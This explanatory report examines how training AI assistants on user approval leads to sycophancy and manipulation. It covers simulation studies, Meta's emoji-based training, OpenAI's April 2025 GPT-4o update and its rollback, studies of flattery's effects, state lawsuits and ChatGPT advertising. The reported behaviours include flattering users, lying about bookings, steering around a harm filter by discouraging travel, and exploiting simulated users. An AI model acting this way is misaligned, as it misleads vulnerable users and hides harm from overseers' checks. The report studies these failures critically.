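Such a model is hard to detect with tests that average over many conversations. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

The team tried two safeguards. The first, adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have believed that the problem was solved. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about tickets and instead discouraged people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful.

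*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting ratings after a simulation of what happens next. A customer who would have praised a false booking confirmation might rate it differently after finding that there is no ticket. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this method produced better outcomes for users than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high. The method is suited to cases where users eventually discover that the assistant misled them, but it offers less protection against preference shift, because a user whose tastes have changed may sincerely approve in hindsight.

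### How closely simulated users resemble people

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cautions that recommender simulations rely on assumptions that may not hold in the real world, and that modelling choices strongly affect the results. In the recommender simulations above, the researchers wrote the rule by which users change. *SimUSER* (2025) instead used language models as the users. Its recommender showed 50 of them only action and horror films, and after more than about 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher. Repeated exposure has a similar effect on people. But a language model might also do this because its training data describes the effect, or because its recent input is full of horror films.

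Simulated users are also often too compliant and too similar to one another, according to *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026). *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a related problem, "user-simulator hacking", in which a model learns phrasings that happen to draw favourable replies from the particular language model playing the user. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. Some of the tactics in Williams and colleagues' study may likewise work only on language models, though flattering users' political opinions probably works on people too.

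El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, checked part of their simulation with people. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that 20 simulated personas would prefer. Content that the study counted as harmful, such as misrepresentation and disinformation, increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some of the relative increases are large because the starting rates were low. The largest, 189%, is a rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's social media posts. In the other model's posts, the same training reduced disinformation from 7.8% to 5.5%. Human participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Descriptions written to please simulated customers therefore also appealed to people, although the participants spent no money.

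Meta has gone further and trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a Meta AI message. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live A/B test, with at least a million user messages for each:

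| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the number of hearts from users rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also said goodbye too often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. This is much milder than the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and a chatbot that ends conversations early is not maximising the time people spend with it. But the test mostly compared averages, which could hide harm to a small group of vulnerable users.

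Experiments on people can test for such harm more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models with participants in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Tests like this can show what a finished model does to people, but not whether it learned this from training on user reactions.

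Answering that second question for a deployed recommender would require comparing two versions, one of them trained so that it could not gain from changing its users. Outsiders cannot train those versions without the firm's data and objective, and probably its cooperation.

### Which changes are legitimate

Teachers, friends and cookery books all change what people want, and few would call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues examined such changes in 2024 with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos but would come to like them if he watched one. The first video is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100. If the system scores each video by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him three gives a total of +100, compared with zero for showing none. The total is −300 if the system uses his original preferences, under which each video is worth −100.

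Using people's original preferences as the standard can stop them from changing their minds. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system using that standard would keep him one even after he began to have doubts. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because it permits any influence that leaves him satisfied.

The numbers would be the same if the videos were piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved. Most people would think much better of that system, so the numbers can't be used to judge whether a change is legitimate. The paper compares eight possible objectives, including one based on the natural preference shifts from the 2022 work, and finds faults in all of them. The most cautious requires that every version of the person, changed or unchanged, consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system can meet this requirement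 only by doing nothing.

Consent explains much of the difference between the piano lessons and the conspiracy videos, since people usually ask for lessons. But it doesn't resolve every case. In another example from the paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She has consented to both, so the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

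Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing a system's incentive to change people. This is often better than giving the system an incentive to keep people the same, because it leaves room for them to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A firm that followed this approach would not have to decide what its users ought to want. However, it would have to stop choosing between versions of its product by measures that improve when users change in profitable ways, such as retention and revenue.

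## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

When Meta trained a chatbot to win heart emojis, it became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. OpenAI had a more serious problem with user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version told people they were geniuses and praised weak ideas. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days.

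OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in more detail how the company trained, tested and approved the update.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI trains its models on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets, just as a feed's ranking depends on the weights in its formula.

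The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal combined with other changes, including to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the signals' weights.

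A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job to open the cereal café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training combines the two signals:

reward = primary score + w × approval score

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
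| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once w exceeds 0.4, even though the primary signal still gives the candid one a higher score. Two changes that each seem safe can together put the flattering answer ahead. If each adds 0.3 to w, the candid answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, but not when they combine them. OpenAI reported that its own changes had looked beneficial individually.

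### The tests before release

OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning people could pass them. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process specifically measured it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

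The update, known internally as HH, did best in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

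OpenAI gives a milder account of these doubts. It says some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack without recording it in the formal review. The difference determines whether OpenAI overrode a vague feeling or a specific warning. The company acknowledges that it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and that this was "the wrong call".

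The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn approval should do well on those even if its advice is bad.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints followed almost immediately. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The A/B test results may still have been accurate for the average user. The Times describes the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have enjoyed the compliments. A company that relies on complaints to find this kind of fault could therefore miss a subtler case.

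The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these crises lasted for weeks or months, so the update, which was available for about four days, cannot explain them all. If flattery contributed, it probably came from how OpenAI had been training GPT-4o more generally. The cases do not establish how much ChatGPT contributed, and OpenAI says it is still unclear whether these people would have become ill anyway.

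### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the Times that the tracking was controversial at first because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

OpenAI also began training on users' preferences before the April update. A Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected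 on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models. One person who worked on GPT-4o described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. The thumbs ratings strengthened an existing approach, and that earlier training may explain why GG was also sycophantic.

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises for, OpenAI said that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success, and that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI also views return visits as a sign of usefulness. HH, the GPT-4o update, is a counterexample, because more people returned to it and OpenAI later decided it should not have released it.

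Heavy use can also be a sign that someone is doing badly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may turn to ChatGPT more often, so this does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But if OpenAI judged success by use alone, it would treat their heavy use as a sign of satisfaction.

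In October 2025 Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the article that Low reposted.

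Neither memo proves that OpenAI planned to attract people with flattery. Faster and more reliable answers would also bring people back, and the company says it had already adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Still, if staff choose between versions by how many daily users each one attracts, they may keep the more flattering one even if they don't want a flattering model.

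### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

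When the models took a clear side on statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, they also endorsed the act 47% of the time. For the typical model, only about 1,430 of 6,560 answers took a clear side, so roughly one answer in ten explicitly endorsed the act.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the person the community had judged to be in the wrong in a dilemma from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

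| Outcome | First imagined dilemma experiment | Second imagined dilemma experiment | Real conflict (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
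| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the real conflicts, the flattering chatbot made people about 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When participants wrote to the other person, about 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

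Making the advice sound neutral and machine-like instead of warm did not reduce its influence on people's judgement of the conflict. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but it influenced their judgement just as strongly. An assistant can therefore be warm without being sycophantic, and labelling advice as AI-written is unlikely to protect people from flattery.

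The experiments have an important gap because they compare approval only with disapproval, not with neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the imagined dilemmas, a community had at least judged the person to be wrong, but nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts. Some people who talked to the disapproving chatbot may have become too hard on themselves. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

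*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a study from November 2026, raises a related doubt about whether flattery is good for business. It compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" one and two sycophantic ones. People were less satisfied with the objective assistant than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). But they did not rate either sycophantic assistant significantly differently from the ordinary one. The average number of exchanges was similar for all four, and lowest for the most sycophantic assistant.

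Taken alone, this suggests that a firm gains little by making an ordinary assistant more flattering. But ordinary assistants may already flatter their users. The sycophantic chatbot that Cheng and colleagues used endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. A firm might therefore gain nothing by making its assistant more flattering, but still lose users by making it much more critical.

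With longer use, people may start to compare their friends with the assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic assistant over several weeks. They consistently felt good during the conversations, but did not become more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. Dealing with other people also came to feel harder and less rewarding. If this happens widely, people could return to an assistant more often partly because it has made talking to other people less appealing.

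### The retirement of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These commitments address the main failures in April, but OpenAI still decides what counts as too much flattery.

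GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and challenged their delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI said that further changes had led to 65% fewer answers that did not fully meet its mental health guidelines. That figure covers more than sycophancy, so it does not measure how much less GPT-5 flattered people.

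OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill, but it gives an idea of how many vulnerable users a test based on averages could overlook.

Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI later set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription could not choose it.

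Some of these users begged Altman to keep the model, while others tried to build their own copies. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated people practise social skills, but that others might grieve its loss as they would a friend's. In users' discussions of ChatGPT, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found some who said they could no longer trust its praise and others who said its validation had improved their mental health.

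OpenAI now lets users choose a tone, such as "friendly", and adjust the assistant's warmth, which is a sensible response to people who miss GPT-4o's manner. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, tone made no difference to the effect of flattery on people's judgement, so OpenAI could offer a warm assistant that still tells users when they are wrong.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to draw users into ever deeper conversations, which produce training data and sell subscriptions. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

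Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks believing he had made a great mathematical discovery because ChatGPT kept telling him so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and counted flattery of Brooks in 91% of the exchanges and agreement with him in 86%. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one. This links flattery to revenue in one case, but does not show that OpenAI trained the model to sell subscriptions through flattery.

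Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under consumer protection law. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). States have used similar laws against social media companies, and in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram.

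OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company said teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are evidence against the claim that ChatGPT takes up most teenagers' time, but they give little information about the few who use it for hours during a crisis.

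The suits may also describe an older product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

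OpenAI has acknowledged that it trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval and released HH because test users liked it. Employees say that HH did best at bringing users back daily and that colleagues objected to its tone. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted to manipulate users. The company withdrew HH within days, which would be odd if it had intended the excessive flattery, although the version it restored had a milder form of the same fault. Florida makes its claims about design "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for allegations that a party believes but does not know first-hand.

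The states may not need to prove such an intention for all their claims. Florida argues, for example, that ChatGPT causes substantial harm that outweighs its benefits and that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A court could judge that claim by the product's effects. What executives knew matters more in the case against Altman, whom Florida accuses of reckless and wilful conduct.

Internal documents could settle some of these questions. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on how it keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI is cooperating, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. The most useful records would be the full A/B results for HH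 and the messages in which staff decided to release it, because they would show the size of the gain in daily returns and whether anyone attributed it to flattery.

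## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI already had a commercial reason to want people to return to ChatGPT because it sells subscriptions, and since February 2026 it has also sold advertising there. Advertising also gives the company a financial interest in what people talk about, because ads can appear in a conversation about running shoes but are not supposed to appear in one about a mental health crisis.

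### From last resort to $3 billion a year

In 2024 Sam Altman said he considered advertising "a last resort", according to The State of Brand, a marketing publication. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him, also in 2024, calling the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". He later softened his position. In an interview quoted by DesignRush, he suggested a fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool, and said OpenAI would never take money to change placement. Even a flat 2% fee would not be quite neutral, because OpenAI would earn more when users bought more expensive products.

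The NYU centre links the change of course to OpenAI's finances. Internal documents obtained by The Information had projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) recounts reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models might prioritise sponsored content in their answers. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements, and Fidji Simo, its head of applications, promised that they would not influence answers. Goldman (2026) notes in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app.

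OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test shows ads only to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off, but then they get fewer messages a day.

The advertising business grew quickly. The figures below come from Babu's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), the OpenAI announcements *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which reports remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer.

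| Date in 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | Revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 1 | over 600 | over $100 million |
| 31 August | over 40 | tens of thousands | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 | over 100,000 since launch | – |
| Before the holiday season | – | – | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | – | – | $3 billion |

An annual rate projects recent income over twelve months, so a shopping holiday inflates it. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if each period had matched the annual rate reported at its end, and December had matched a rate of $3 billion a year, advertising would have brought in only about $1.2 billion this year. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion.

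Microsoft's Copilot also carries advertisements. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google has shown them in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, on desktop computers since May 2025, and had added eleven countries by that December. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately staying out of consumer advertising as of May, and describes the company as a platform for businesses. Refusing advertisements costs such a firm less than it would cost OpenAI because, according to The State of Brand, only about 6.5% of ChatGPT's users pay.

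### How a conversational advertisement is chosen

OpenAI has published only an outline of its advertising system. Microsoft engineers have described theirs in much more detail in *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and have tested the design on live traffic. Both systems have to decide whether to show an advertisement, find candidates that suit the conversation, and choose among them.

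For the first decision, Microsoft's system applies fixed rules on policy and privacy. A model trained on human judgements then estimates whether an advertisement would help with what the user is doing. In training, this model gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for missing a suitable moment and loses 2 for showing an advertisement where it does not belong. If p is the probability that the moment is suitable, the average scores are:

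show = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

stay silent = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Showing an advertisement scores higher than not showing one only when p is above 0.6. With equal penalties the threshold would be 0.5, so the system is modestly more cautious, and the company can change that by editing one number. In an A/B test against Microsoft's existing system, the new one still increased the coverage of advertisements by 74% and revenue per thousand, a standard advertising measure, by 22%.

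According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says its guardrails keep ads out of unsuitable conversations, including those in which users are emotionally vulnerable. During the February test, it excluded ads from conversations about health, mental health and politics. OpenAI has not published how often the guardrails fail or how it weighs a bad placement against a lost sale.

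Matching advertisements to a conversation is harder than matching them to a search query because the user's last message may make no sense alone. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for a hot beach holiday at Christmas with a direct flight from Heathrow of at most 12 hours, sees some suggestions, and replies, "Anything not in the Caribbean." The system combines this with the earlier conditions and writes three searches, for beach holidays in the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa. It then discards near-duplicates and an inland British property before choosing three advertisements. It also reads the assistant's answer, since the places and brands mentioned there make the user's need more specific.

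To match advertisements, ChatGPT's system uses the current conversation, the advertisement's text and the page it links to. If the user has left personalisation on, it also uses signals from elsewhere in ChatGPT, which in the February test included past chats. Advertisers can add "context hints" describing whom a product suits and when. OpenAI's *Create ad groups for ChatGPT* gives the example of cushioned shoes for beginners training for their first five-kilometre run. The hints help with matching but do not guarantee that an advertisement will appear in a particular conversation.

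Advertisements in ChatGPT can be only loosely matched to a user's question. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asked how to build muscle. ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and an advertisement for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, appeared below it. The researchers also tested context hints on substitute ranking models, because OpenAI's is not public. The hints moved an advertisement up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the dataset.

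The remaining candidates enter what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Such an auction usually works like the second-price auctions that Amazon described to its sellers, except that the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

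B wins despite the lower bid and pays about $2.50, the bid at which its score (2.50 × 0.8) would equal A's score of 2.0. OpenAI has not said whether its formula works exactly like this, how it measures relevance or whether it sets a reserve price. Advertisers see their own bids and prices but not the runner-up's score, so they would struggle to detect the kind of change the FTC accuses Amazon of making to its auctions.

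OpenAI first charged advertisers by the number of views. It added payment per click in May, and by the end of August most campaigns were either billed per click or aimed at outcomes such as a purchase. This gives OpenAI a reason to favour advertisements that people will act on, which overlap with the most relevant ones but are not always the same.

The winning advertisement appears below the answer in a labelled box with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short text and usually a picture. In October OpenAI also announced a test of picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a September test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with the advertiser's agent.

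### What the promise covers

OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Read plainly, this means that no company can buy a mention in an answer, and that OpenAI will not tell the model to favour a sponsor, although many models would do so if instructed. This substantial commitment separates ChatGPT's advertisements from a shop ranking in which sponsored products push ordinary ones down the page.

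The promise does not cover decisions that affect every answer and favour no particular advertiser. Suppose that advertisements follow 30% of answers that name a product and 10% of the rest. A version of ChatGPT that names products in 30% of its answers would show advertisements after 16% of all answers. A version that names products in 40% of its answers would show advertisements after 18%, an eighth more. If OpenAI compared the two in an A/B test and counted revenue, the second would have an advantage. If OpenAI then chose the second version, ChatGPT would name products more often, although no advertisement had influenced any single answer.

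Showing advertisements during image generation gives OpenAI a reason to encourage people to make images, and personalising advertisements gives it a reason to encourage people to keep their chat history. OpenAI also decides how many messages free users lose if they refuse advertisements. A promise about ChatGPT's answers does not clearly cover Sponsored Agents, which are advertisers' agents inside the same app.

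*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay published by the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers are a second customer and the one with the real money, so developers will start to optimise their users for advertisers. This is a prediction about incentives, and OpenAI disputes it. According to CMOtech, the company said in January that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March it said that advertisements had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. But users can only lose trust over something they notice, and they could easily miss a slight increase in product recommendations.

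An outsider could test the narrow promise fairly well. ChatGPT lets advertisers target by location, so researchers could buy advertisements for several small brands in randomly chosen regions, then ask ChatGPT the same questions from accounts inside and outside those regions. If its answers named those brands more often where the advertisements ran, the promise would be false. Comparing free accounts with paid ones is a weaker test, because if both used the same model, a bias built into it would appear in both.

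To settle the wider question, which no test of that kind could do, an auditor would need OpenAI's records of how it chose between versions of ChatGPT. The records would have to show whether advertising revenue was one of the measures and whether the versions it chose mentioned products more often.

### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa on 5 August 2026, is the first detailed outside study of the advertisements. Their sock-puppet audit used 91 simulated accounts designed to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team used 335 prompts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. Zhang and colleagues, who reused the data, reported 127,801 conversations, which works out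 at roughly one advertisement for every 35.

Retailers and information companies accounted for about 57% of the advertisements. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product. All were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text, which supports OpenAI's claim about how it displays advertisements but does not show whether the answers above them had changed.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an advertisement (the chance of seeing one divided by the chance of not seeing one) by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 multiplied them by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If a poorer account had a 4% chance of seeing an advertisement, an account $50,000 richer would have a chance of about 1.5%.

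That calculation is sensitive to rounding. A true ratio of 0.975 or 0.985 would also appear as roughly 0.98, and compounding those ratios over $50,000 gives 0.28 and 0.47. The calculation also assumes that each $1,000 matters equally at every level of income.

The finding does not prove that OpenAI or its advertisers target people by income. The team based its accounts on the characteristics of neighbourhoods, so an account's income was tied to its location. A supermarket or phone company that advertised only near its branches could produce the same pattern without considering income. The simulated users' conversations may also have differed in ways that attracted more advertisements. The study's more than 127,000 conversations come from only 91 accounts, which limits what it can establish about differences between groups. The researchers found no significant effect of race but say their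 sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving accounts in the same neighbourhood prompts that are identical except that some mention a tight budget. Location could not explain a difference between the two groups. The gap may be wider among real users than in the audit, since people with less money are probably less likely to pay for a plan without advertisements.

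### What chatbot sites share with other companies

OpenAI also promises that advertisers will not see users' conversations and will receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Some other chatbot sites send outside companies far more. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the data that their browser sent out:

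| What the site sent to outside companies | Chatbots, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Any information | 17 |
| The conversation's web address or identifier | 15 |
| Readable text of the prompt and part of the answer | 3 |

The three that sent readable text, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent it to Microsoft Clarity, which records what visitors see and do on a page so that the site's owner can replay it. SeaArt also sent conversation identifiers to 12 destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and Yandex.

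An identifier lets the recipient link several pieces of data to the same conversation, but it does not reveal what someone wrote. If the conversation's address opens without a login, the recipient may also be able to read the conversation. For ChatGPT, Jazlan and colleagues found an identifier going to an outside company but no text from the prompt.

Users can be tracked even on assistants that carry no advertisements. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, put a keyword from the prompt into the page title, and a customer-support tool on the site sent that title to the tool's maker. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies, but Google and Meta run large advertising businesses and have little need for an outside company to collect data for them.

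The study used one prompt in Chrome, which did not block trackers, and could not show what the recipients did with the data. Private chat modes reduced the sharing substantially.

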